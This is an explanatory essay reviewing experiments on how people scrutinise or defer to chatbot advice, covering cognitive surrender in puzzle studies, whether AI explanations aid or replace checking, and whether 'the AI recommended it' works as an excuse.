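The best evidence for making people accountable still comes from one experiment with students, in which the effect depended heavily on what they had to justify. To encourage more checking, an organisation should lead people to expect questions about whether their final decision was right, including when the aid was wrong or omitted something. A company that measures how quickly managers approve reports gives them a reason to accept whatever the chatbot recommends. If it criticises them for using a chatbot at all, they may reject good advice or hide that they took it.

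Accuracy is easy to judge in a simulated cockpit, where the experimenter knows what every gauge showed. The director may have to wait years to find out whether closing the warehouse was a mistake, and he may never know what would have happened if it had stayed open. But he can ask the manager about her checks right away. According to Cummings, the students in the 2000 experiment had to justify both their strategies and their outcomes, so the experiment doesn't establish that questions about the process alone would be enough.

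The director would also have to ask questions that she can't answer from the chatbot's memo alone. She can explain why the warehouse should close by repeating the memo's three paragraphs on freight costs and lease terms. But to tell him which figures she compared with the original invoices and which lease terms the memo leaves out, she will need to have opened the invoices and the lease.

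## How closely do people check answers from a chatbot?

Most people who ask a chatbot for help don't expect anyone to ask what they checked. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what people do with a chatbot's answers when nobody will question them. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny cognitive surrender, and contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool and keeps thinking about the rest. For example, a manager is offloading if she has a chatbot add up the freight costs and then asks herself whether the total is plausible, but surrendering if she pastes in the whole report and copies out the chatbot's verdict.

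### Wrong answers planted in a chatbot

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* tells the history of the test's best-known puzzle, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Every puzzle in the test has a tempting answer like this that people can find to be wrong with a little arithmetic.

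In Study 1, 359 people solved the puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as much as they liked. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one on each puzzle, at random, with a short explanation. Participants didn't know this and could write down any answer they wanted.

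People without AI solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to a chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. These figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it did slightly better overall, at about 51 per cent. If they had used a chatbot of any other quality in the same way, it would have helped them as long as it was right on more than 36 per cent of the puzzles, because

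(45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 0.36

### How much of this was surrender?

Many of the people behind the 79.8 per cent figure would have given the planted wrong answer anyway, so the figure does not show that four in five stopped thinking once they had asked the chatbot. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) point out in *Is the cognitive reflection test a measure of both reflection and intuition?* that each puzzle reliably brings the same wrong answer to mind. People working alone got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong. According to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw said that people in such studies generally give either the tempting answer or the correct one. Someone who never read the chatbot's reply would therefore have been counted as following its wrong answers about half the time.

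The fall in accuracy gives a better idea of the damage. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points across all the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, but people saw its answer on only 52.8 per cent of them. If the chatbot had no effect on the other puzzles, accuracy fell by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points, on those where people consulted it. The assumption is reasonable, since people in Study 2 who hardly used the chatbot did about as well as people without one. Out of every 100 times that people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they adopted it about 80 times. They would otherwise have been right in about 27 of these cases and probably wrong in the other 53.

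However, accuracy doesn't fully measure how much thinking people skip. Someone who would have struggled with a puzzle for three minutes and still got it wrong loses no accuracy by copying the chatbot's wrong answer, but she skips three minutes of thinking. Another person may work out that the ball costs 5 cents, read the chatbot's explanation of why it costs 10, and conclude that she misread the question. She gives the same wrong answer as the first person, even though she thought about the problem before deferring.

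Shaw and Nave's measure of surrender can't distinguish someone who checks a chatbot's explanation line by line and misses the mistake from someone who accepts the answer without checking, because it depends entirely on the final answer. They pooled their experiments and took the cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In 73.2 per cent of these cases, people followed the wrong answer, which was counted as surrender. In 19.7 per cent, people rejected it and solved the puzzle, which was counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1 per cent, people rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong. The term "offloading" fits poorly here, because these people rejected the chatbot's answer, whereas people who offload arithmetic to a calculator generally use its answer.

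Study 2 tested whether people surrender more when they are in a hurry. About half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. They opened the chat slightly less often than people with unlimited time (49.9 per cent of puzzles against 53.9) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3 per cent against 74.6). In the pooled analysis, time pressure did increase surrender relative to offloading, but mostly because fewer of the people who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one.

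When a question has no tempting wrong answer, people are unlikely to match a chatbot's mistake by coincidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* used questions that its AI model nearly always got wrong, about small details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. Among people who earned nothing for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2 per cent for those with access to it. People with AI were also less willing to admit ignorance. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 6 per cent of the questions, compared with 36 per cent for people without it.

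The AI must have led some participants to give wrong answers where they would otherwise have given right ones. But people can't work out a film trivia answer, such as the colour of a turtle, by thinking harder, and the participants had no particular reason to expect a chatbot to be bad at such questions. The result is therefore strong evidence that people relied on the AI, but only weak evidence that they gave up reasoning they would otherwise have done.

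### What payment and feedback changed

In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, 450 people did the puzzles online. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2 per cent against 87.6), so a general suspicion of the chatbot does not explain the difference.

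But payment and feedback also made people better at the puzzles themselves. Everyone did one puzzle without AI, which makes a comparison possible. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved:

| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell by 11.7 percentage points in the first group and 18.7 in the second. The two groups lost a similar share of the answers they would otherwise have got right, 28 and 29 per cent. The figures without AI rest on one puzzle per person, so the difference in percentage points may be due to chance. Still, the table gives no evidence that payment and feedback made a wrong chatbot less harmful. People who are better at puzzles will reject more wrong answers even if they are no more inclined to check.

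The film questions separate these two effects, because extra effort doesn't help much with remembering a film. In an experiment with 843 people, some gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. People without AI did about as well either way, getting 28 per cent right without payment and 27 per cent with it. Among people with AI, payment raised accuracy from 11 to 16 per cent, as they asked for advice less often. Payment therefore reduced reliance on bad advice, but people with AI still did much worse than people without it.

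Payment differs from personal accountability, which Shaw and Nave list among the influences that researchers have yet to test. Their Study 3 also combined payment with feedback, which tells people directly when the chatbot has misled them. A manager who closes a warehouse on a chatbot's advice may not learn for years that the advice was wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback without payment. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the researchers had it argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

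When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model's fifth argument persuaded 95 per cent of those it had always advised correctly and 61 per cent of those it had always misled. In a second experiment, where students received no feedback, it persuaded 90 per cent of those it had advised correctly and 89 per cent of those it had misled, so four wrong answers in a row had almost no effect on its influence.

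The fifth question in these experiments was one the students had felt unsure about. In a third experiment, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average. Among students who had received feedback, a model with a perfect record persuaded 67 per cent to abandon the right answer, while one that had always been wrong persuaded 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The students who gave in had already formed a correct view, so their mistake was deferring to the model rather than failing to consider the question.

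Students in these experiments also seem to have weighed what they were told. Their first conversation was about a question they felt very sure about, before the model had a track record. When it disagreed with them, it persuaded 84 per cent if it was right and 57 per cent if it was wrong. On the questions they felt least sure about, it was just as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. People seem to check a chatbot's claims against what they know, which doesn't help on the subjects they are most likely to ask about. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to make things up.

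### Confidence after using AI

In Study 1, people with AI rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 per cent on average, compared with 65.3 per cent for people without it. Their accuracy was about five points higher, so AI raised confidence roughly twice as much as accuracy. People without AI were overconfident by about 20 points, and those with it by about 26.

The gap between confidence and accuracy is larger in the experiments where the AI was wrong more often. For the film questions, average confidence without payment was 29.6 out of 100 among people without AI and 75.9 among people with it, although those with AI got far fewer answers right. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students' confidence on the fifth question rose from 21 to 76 per cent after the conversation, while their accuracy fell from 51 to 47 per cent.

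Higher confidence doesn't prove that people thought less, because a person who gets a second opinion from a source that is usually right should feel more certain. These participants didn't know that the researchers had rigged the source. Stronger evidence comes from Shaw and Nave's Study 3, in which people rated their confidence in each answer separately. Their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. If they had been checking its answers, they should have felt surer of the right ones. Still, the answers people felt surer of were more often correct.

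Using AI can also make people more confident in their own abilities. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 300 people to plan events such as a camping trip and randomly gave some of them an AI's plan. Those who saw it became more confident in the AI and themselves. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites similar work by Fernandes and colleagues, in which chatbot use inflated people's confidence in their own ability without a matching gain in skill. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) draws one explanation from several studies: a fluent answer removes the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check.

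### Effort in ordinary work

Unlike a puzzle with a definite answer, a memo or a plan can go wrong by leaving something out. In an earlier experiment, Colombatto and colleagues asked 200 people to plan events and let them choose, for each event, whether to see an AI's plan. The researchers had secretly removed one important step from every AI plan. People asked to see the AI's plan 81 per cent of the time. When they saw it, their own plans included the missing step in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent when they declined.

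This resembles the omission errors in the cockpit experiments, since people overlooked what the machine left out. But people chose whether to take the advice, and those who declined it may have been better planners. Plans written with the advice still covered 55 per cent of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27 per cent for plans written without it. Similarly, a manager could get a fuller memo from a chatbot than she would have written herself, but be less likely to notice that it omits the penalty for ending the lease early.

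Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for at work. For each example, the workers said whether they had thought critically and whether different kinds of thinking had taken more or less effort than without AI. They reported critical thinking in about 60 per cent of the examples. They reported less of it when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task.

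The workers mostly said that thinking took less effort with AI, but they didn't necessarily check less. Some described spending less time gathering information and more time verifying what the AI had written. The survey also misses the most important failures, because people can't report accepting a false claim if they didn't notice it was false. Workers who found a task easy may also have remembered it as needing little critical thought. *PAUSE* (2026), a questionnaire that draws on this survey, covers specific habits, such as checking a statistic against an independent source before using it. One question requires people to evaluate a claim, so the questionnaire doesn't rely entirely on self-reports.

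An experiment from before ChatGPT provides better evidence of reduced effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications, randomly assigning them a better AI system, a worse one or none. Recruiters with the better system spent less time on each application and followed its recommendations more readily than those with the worse system, and their assessments were less accurate. Checking a better adviser less can be sensible, as the earlier example of the consultant showed, but these recruiters reduced their effort so much that they lost more accuracy than the better system added.

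Dell'Acqua's result is the strongest evidence here that AI can reduce scrutiny, because he randomly varied the system's quality and recorded how long people worked. But the system scored job applicants, and recruiters couldn't question it as they could a chatbot.

### More accurate systems

A chatbot of late 2026 would rarely get a bat-and-ball puzzle wrong unless instructed to. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the film researchers' questions correctly, although all three failed on the hardest one. The losses in these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much people lose from using current systems. If people responded to a chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time as participants did in Shaw and Nave's Study 1, they would solve 69 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 46 per cent on their own. Nave said in the interview with The Capitol Forum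 that it makes sense to surrender to an AI that is right.

People can end up accepting fewer wrong answers from a better chatbot even if its accuracy leads them to stop checking altogether. Suppose a chatbot gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and its users catch a fifth of the errors. They accept 160 wrong answers. If its successor gets 20 wrong and users catch none, they accept 20.

However, the errors that remain may be harder to catch. Anyone can check the price of a ball in a minute, but a good system is more likely to fail on an obscure point of law or a figure that the user has no way of knowing. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were worst at telling good arguments from bad on the questions they knew least about. They also trusted the model from the start and lost trust only when feedback showed them its errors. When a system seldom errs, users have few chances to learn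 where it does. Shaw worries that people who have seen AI do well at programming will also trust it on subjects where it is less reliable.

Researchers don't yet know how often people would catch these rare errors, partly because measuring this requires a large sample. If Shaw and Nave had planted errors on 2 per cent of the puzzles in Study 1, there would have been about 33 errors across all 238 people with access to the chatbot. At the rate they consulted it, they would have seen about 18 of them.

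## Do an AI's reasons invite checking or replace it?

In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, the chatbot gave a short explanation with every answer, and most people who saw a wrong answer followed it. They could have found the mistake by comparing the explanation with the puzzle, but the explanation may have convinced them that they didn't need to check.

The manager can both check a chatbot's written reasons and repeat them to her director. If she checks them, they should help her reject bad advice while still accepting good advice.

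But if she was going to check the report mainly to have an answer for him, she no longer needs to, because the chatbot's reasons give her one. Reasons should then make her follow the advice more often, whether it is good or bad. Both predictions allow for more agreement when the chatbot is right, so the useful evidence comes from cases when it is wrong.

### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for projects that tackle social problems, with up to $1 million in funding. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, ran a field experiment in its Global Health Equity Challenge. They had 228 people screen 48 real proposals and decide which met the minimum standard for the next round. Seventy-two of the screeners worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, and the researchers counted them as experts. The other 156 were volunteers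 from its wider community.

GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. Screeners saw no recommendation in one condition, only the recommendation in another, and both the recommendation and GPT-4's written reasons for it in the third. Lane and colleagues randomly assigned each screener to two of the three conditions. The screeners made 3,002 decisions, or about 13 each.

The latest version of the results dates from 2026. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the software company Okoone, gives the rates of agreement. Wright (2026) quotes the findings on quality in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. A panel of four experts set the standard for a good decision.

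| Condition | Decisions that matched GPT-4's recommendation | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54% | – |
| Recommendation only | about 75% | Better than without AI |
| Recommendation with reasons | about 75% | No better than without AI |

Screeners without AI made the same decision as the unseen AI recommendation 54 per cent of the time, so they would have disagreed with it in about 46 decisions out of 100. If seeing the recommendation pushed nobody away from it, then showing it to screeners turned about 21 of those 46 disagreements into agreement, nearly half.

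Reasons made screeners even more likely to follow GPT-4 when it recommended rejection. Since overall agreement rates were so close, this increase must have been small as a share of all decisions, or screeners must have less often followed recommendations to advance a proposal. Okoone reports that screeners who saw reasons advanced fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected, but rejected substantially more that the panel would have advanced.

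The kind of mistake a screener makes matters even if the total number of mistakes stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 100 proposals deserve to advance. One screener wrongly rejects 10 of them and advances 20 weak ones, while another wrongly rejects 18 and advances 12 weak ones. Each makes 30 mistakes. Later judges can still turn down the weak proposals, but they will probably never see the eight additional good ones that the second screener rejected.

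The 2026 paper, as Wright quotes it, attributes the harm to persuasive text replacing independent verification. The increase in wrong rejections is good evidence that reasons can do harm, because the researchers assigned the conditions at random. It is weaker evidence that screeners stopped checking, since a screener who wrongly rejects a proposal may have skipped most of it, or may have read all of it and found GPT-4's argument convincing.

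The experiment also didn't vary whether screeners had to answer for their decisions, so it can't show that they used the reasons as a defence. The pattern would fit that explanation, since a written case against a proposal gives a screener something to cite, much as a decoy did for Simonson's students. The researchers connect the pattern to negativity bias, the tendency to weigh bad news more heavily than good.

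### What changed between versions

The 2024 paper's findings were more favorable to explanations. Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal, whether or not they saw the AI's reasons. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on objective criteria, which depend on facts, seeing its reasons made no difference to how often screeners followed it. On subjective criteria, which depend on opinion, screeners followed GPT-4 12 percentage points more often if they saw its reasons. Experts and non-experts responded alike.

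Lane and colleagues also tracked screeners' mouse movements. On objective criteria, screeners who clicked around more in GPT-4's recommendation to fail a proposal were more likely to overrule it, especially if it came with reasons. On subjective criteria, those who engaged more agreed with GPT-4 more, particularly if they saw no reasons. So some people seem to use reasons to find mistakes. But screeners chose how much to click, and a person who already doubts a recommendation is likely to look harder at it.

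In 2025 the team emphasized compliance. The conference abstract of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* reports a 19 per cent increase in agreement with AI, but the working paper's abstract, reprinted under the same title on the blog Ethical Psychology (2025), reports an increase of 19 percentage points. The second wording fits the later figures better, because a 19-point increase from 54 per cent gives 73 per cent, close to the 75 per cent in the table, while a 19 per cent increase gives only 64.

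In the 2025 version, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, and adding reasons to the recommendation made no further difference. In the 2026 version, only the recommendation without reasons improved decisions. The experiment hadn't changed, so the researchers presumably measured or analysed quality differently. The finding that reasons don't improve on a recommendation alone is therefore more secure than the finding that they cancel its benefit.

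### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

MIT Solve later used a different AI tool to screen applications. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes an audit of 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed, in which human reviewers agreed with 70 of its decisions. The tool's reasons were less reliable. In 53 per cent of the cases where the tool and the reviewers both rejected an application, the reviewers thought at least one of the tool's stated reasons was wrong.

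This makes it less likely that people can catch bad advice by looking for bad reasons. A reviewer who overruled the tool whenever she found a wrong reason would have overturned more than half of these rejections, even though people who had judged the applications themselves agreed with the rejections. A wrong reason is still good grounds for looking at the application again, but the reviewer can't infer from it which decision is correct.

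The text also needn't describe how the model reached its recommendation. Lane and colleagues point out that a language model produces the recommendation and the reasons through the same process of predicting likely text. A screener who checks the reasons is therefore checking a supporting argument that may have played no part in producing the recommendation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) supports this concern, finding that good written explanations didn't reliably help with five tasks. The judges in that study were language models, though, so the result is weak evidence about people.

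### Trust and responsibility

An explanation may prompt people to check an AI's output and also make them trust it more. In a 2026 experiment, *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to measure both effects. They had 200 people classify prices online with an AI's help and showed some of them an explanation of how particular features had contributed to the AI's output.

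The researchers counted negative consultations, in which someone gives up a correct first judgment for a wrong recommendation. This measure is stricter than the rate at which people followed the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments, because it excludes people who would have been wrong anyway. In a positive consultation, someone corrects a mistake by following good advice.

Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches, after the researchers accounted for trust and responsibility. But they also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both beliefs were associated with making harmful switches more often. The researchers found no comparable effects on helpful switches.

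They reached these conclusions through a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the routes by which it might work. In the simplest version, researchers estimate *a*, the amount by which explanations raise trust. They then estimate *b*, the increase in harmful switches that goes with each additional point of trust among people who saw the same kind of explanation. The route through trust is a × b, and the direct effect, c′, is whatever remains:

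total effect = c′ + (a × b)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that explanations directly prevent 6 harmful switches in every 100 decisions. They also raise trust by one point, and each point goes with 4 more harmful switches. The total effect is −6 + (1 × 4) = −2, so explanations help slightly. If they raised trust by two points, the total would be +2, a slight harm. Statisticians call this competitive mediation because the direct and indirect effects oppose each other. An experiment that reported only the total could find almost no effect even though explanations were changing people's behaviour in both ways.

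However, Matschak and colleagues randomized who saw explanations but not who trusted the AI, so their mediation analysis can't establish that trust causes the harmful switches. Someone who knows little about prices may both trust the AI more and give up correct guesses more easily. A person who has just followed the AI may also be more inclined to call it responsible.

Even the direct effect in this experiment has the same problem, because it starts from how transparent people thought the AI was, another belief the researchers measured but didn't assign. The randomisation can show that explanations changed people's beliefs about the AI. Concluding that those beliefs then changed their decisions requires assuming that nothing else explains the connection.

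To test the route through responsibility, researchers would have to assign responsibility themselves. In the diagnosis experiment described earlier, they did, and clinicians who shared responsibility with an AI agreed with it more, as this account predicts. But agreement with good advice counted too, so the result doesn't show whether sharing responsibility led to more harmful switches.

### Agreeing with the conclusion

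If the manager already thinks the warehouse should close, she may see little reason to examine a memo that agrees with her. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people find errors in the reasoning a model writes to support its answer. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture and description of a social situation, along with a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable.

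The researchers left some of the reasoning intact. In the rest, they removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
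| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

15.5 per cent of people reported an error in intact reasoning, so some of the other reports were probably guesses. If people guessed at the same rate throughout, they really noticed about 28 per cent of the missing steps and 63 per cent of the contradictions. They may notice even fewer in ordinary use, where nobody asks them whether the reasoning contains an error.

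People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error. The correlation was −.29, so agreement accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in error reports. People who find an error may also agree less as a result, and participants answered the question about errors first. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) cite this correlation in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* as showing that agreement can reduce scrutiny, but a correlation can't establish that. Researchers could test the claim by asking people for their own verdict, then giving them the same flawed reasoning in support of either that verdict or the opposite one, chosen at random.

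The experiment offers better evidence about tone, because Park and colleagues varied it at random. Confident wording, such as "without doubt", reduced the odds that people reported an error by about 39 per cent compared with neutral wording. If half of the readers would otherwise have reported one, that share would fall to 38 per cent. Part of the decrease may come from fewer false alarms. Confident wording had no measurable effect on agreement or trust, so people can become less critical of an argument without becoming more convinced of its conclusion.

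### Making checks cheaper

Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an older account of why people ignore explanations that could have helped them. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. They therefore expect people to engage with an explanation if it is simpler than doing the task themselves.

In one earlier experiment, an AI summarised a passage for a reading comprehension task and explained its summary. People could check its answer by reading the passage or by studying the summary and explanation. Vasconcelos notes that the two methods were equally hard, so it is unsurprising that people simply accepted the AI's answer. With a maze, by contrast, finding a way through may take several minutes, but anyone can follow a line drawn through it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

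GPT-4's reasons at MIT Solve were probably much easier to read than to check. A screener can quickly read a paragraph about why a proposal isn't innovative enough, but to find out whether the paragraph is right, they still have to read the proposal and form an opinion.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people evaluate an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. Each person saw eight claims and could open the two documents behind each verdict with a click. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, others read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and others received no explanation. For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

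Participants rated the documents as the most useful source in every condition, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less often when they also had a written explanation, which supports the worry that explanations replace checking. But they turned to the documents when an explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. People who trusted the AI less also relied more on the documents, although this is a correlation.

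Placing the documents on the page may have mattered a lot. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, an AI gave links to outside sources, and participants clicked on at least one only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Time may matter too. In Warren and colleagues' own pilot sessions, which had no time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes per claim and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict. Employers make much the same change when they give staff an AI and a tight deadline.

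People who check an explanation only when it looks flawed can miss omissions, because an explanation with something missing often looks fine. In Park and colleagues' experiment, missing steps were the errors people noticed least. The manager may open the lease if the chatbot's memo contradicts itself about the rent, but she has no such prompt if the memo omits the penalty for ending the lease early.

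A system could instead present evidence on both sides and leave the conclusion to the user, which researchers call evaluative AI. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared this with a conventional explanation for people reporting illegal content online under the EU's Digital Services Act. Evaluative AI improved their accuracy and their handling of the AI's errors, but the median decision took 236 seconds instead of 204. When the AI was right, people identified the correct legal provision in 82.0 per cent of decisions with evaluative AI, compared with 86.7 per cent with the conventional explanation. That difference could be due to chance, though the data don't rule out a considerable loss of accuracy. Although people made more accurate decisions overall with evaluative AI, it didn't reliably improve the reasons they wrote in their reports.

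### When reasons help

The earlier model of when the manager checks a recommendation can connect these results, because an explanation can change how much effort a check takes, how likely an error seems, how easily a check would find it, and how much of the loss she expects to bear.

With the original numbers, a check costs $3,000 and is worth $5,000 to her, so she checks. A persuasive memo might convince her that the chance of an error is 4 per cent when it is still 10. The check then seems worth only $2,000, so she skips it. If the memo also gives the invoice number behind each figure and the page of the lease behind each term, a check might cost only $1,000. She would then check, even though the memo has persuaded her just as much. But if she also feels that the chatbot bears half of the responsibility, the check is worth only $1,000 to her, which is no more than it costs, so she gains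 nothing from it.

The evidence best fits the view that an explanation improves scrutiny when it lets people test the conclusion against something outside the explanation, with much less effort than doing the task themselves. The effort saved also has to outweigh the trust the explanation creates and the responsibility it takes away. The documents in the fact-checking experiment came close to meeting these conditions. GPT-4's opinions on subjective criteria didn't, because no separate fact could settle them.

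People also need to know enough to recognise an error. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts diagnosing skin disease deferred to AI assistance even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. A doctor can compare an explanation with the skin lesion and with others she has seen, whereas a layperson may have only the explanation. Experts at MIT Solve were no more resistant to the AI than other screeners, but they counted as experts because of their ties to the organisation, not necessarily because they knew about health projects.

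Researchers could test the condition directly by giving every screener the same written reasons and showing half of them the passage of the proposal each claim refers to. They would plant false claims in some of the reasons and leave an important fact out of others. If the condition is right, the passages should help screeners catch the false claims but help much less with the missing facts, because a screener would still have to read the rest of the proposal to find them.

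## Does "the AI recommended it" work as an excuse?

The manager who closes a warehouse on a chatbot's advice can tell her director that the chatbot recommended it. This excuse protects her only if he accepts it, and it gives her a reason to skip checks beforehand only if she expects him to. Whether the excuse works therefore depends on how responsible people feel when a machine advises them and how responsible others think they are.

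### What users and onlookers think

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, compared how people judged their own responsibility with how observers judged it. They paired up 60 engineering students for a simulated quality-control job. One student in each pair, the actor, looked at rectangles of different heights and decided whether each represented an intact or a defective item. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped, so nobody could do the job well by eye. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item. The other student, the observer, sat behind the actor and watched. Each pair judged 100 items with a system that was right 69 per cent of the time and 100 with one that was right 87 per cent of the time.

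The researchers defined responsibility as the actor's own contribution to the decisions. If X is the actor's decision and Y is the system's verdict, then

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X) is how unpredictable the actor's decisions are, and H(X|Y) is how unpredictable they are to someone who has seen the light. The score runs from 0 for an actor who always obeys the light to 1 for one who ignores it. Suppose the light is red half the time and the actor follows it 90 per cent of the time, whichever colour it shows. H(X) is then 1 and H(X|Y) is 0.47, so her responsibility is 47 per cent. Like the override rate, this measure doesn't show whether the actor's reasons were good or bad.

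A perfectly rational person would have scored 69 per cent with the poorer system and 12 per cent with the better one. Real people scored 81 and 49 per cent, so they interfered with the better system far more than they should have. Their response rates imply that they judged about 81 per cent of items correctly with the better system, when following the light would have got 87 per cent right.

Actors and observers then rated the actor's responsibility from 1 to 7:

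| | With the poorer system | With the better system |
|---|---|---|
| Actors' ratings | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' ratings | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Observers made about half as much allowance for the better machine as the actors did. The questions were about how far the actor had relied on the light, not whether she deserved blame for a mistake, so applying the result to excuses requires an inference. Douer and Meyer make that inference themselves, warning that managers may blame employees who were right to trust a system. In their earlier research on a factory control room, managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified.

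People who feel less responsible for a decision when a system helps them make it can be right. In a companion paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer conclude that a person working with a far more capable system will contribute little to the result, even if her formal role is important.

Sharing a decision with a machine may also weaken people's sense of responsibility no more than sharing it with another person does. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had people make decisions in a money-sharing game with either another person or a machine. Participants felt about as responsible and as guilty with a machine as with a person. But nobody in that comparison decided alone, so we can't tell from it whether having a partner of either kind reduces the sense of responsibility.

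### Choosing not to know

A person can also protect herself by not finding out why the AI recommended something. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans. There were 2,512 participants, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). Each saw pairs of unemployed applicants, and the AI put one applicant's chance of defaulting below 10 per cent and the other's above 90 per cent. Participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see the reasons for it.

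Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 per cent of participants chose to see the AI's prediction about a loan, but only about 45 per cent chose to see the reasons for it. Some participants earned a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others earned a dollar only if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* reports that participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to seek predictions and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations.

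When the explanation revealed that the AI had counted an applicant's race or gender against them, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to favour an equal allocation, a rise from about 18 to 26 per cent. A participant who wanted the dollar therefore had a reason not to look at the explanation. When Chan replaced race and gender with arbitrary details, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared.

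These participants avoided the information that might have made the profitable choice uncomfortable. They weren't simply saving effort, since those with money at stake were keener than the others to see the prediction. The manager might also leave a chatbot's reasons unread because she suspects they would oblige her to keep the warehouse open, and she could then truthfully say she hadn't known them.

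"The AI recommended it" is a poor excuse if others know that the loan officer chose not to check the recommendation for bias. Chan let third parties penalise the loan officers. They took 13.3 per cent of the earnings of officers who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51 per cent higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the prediction.

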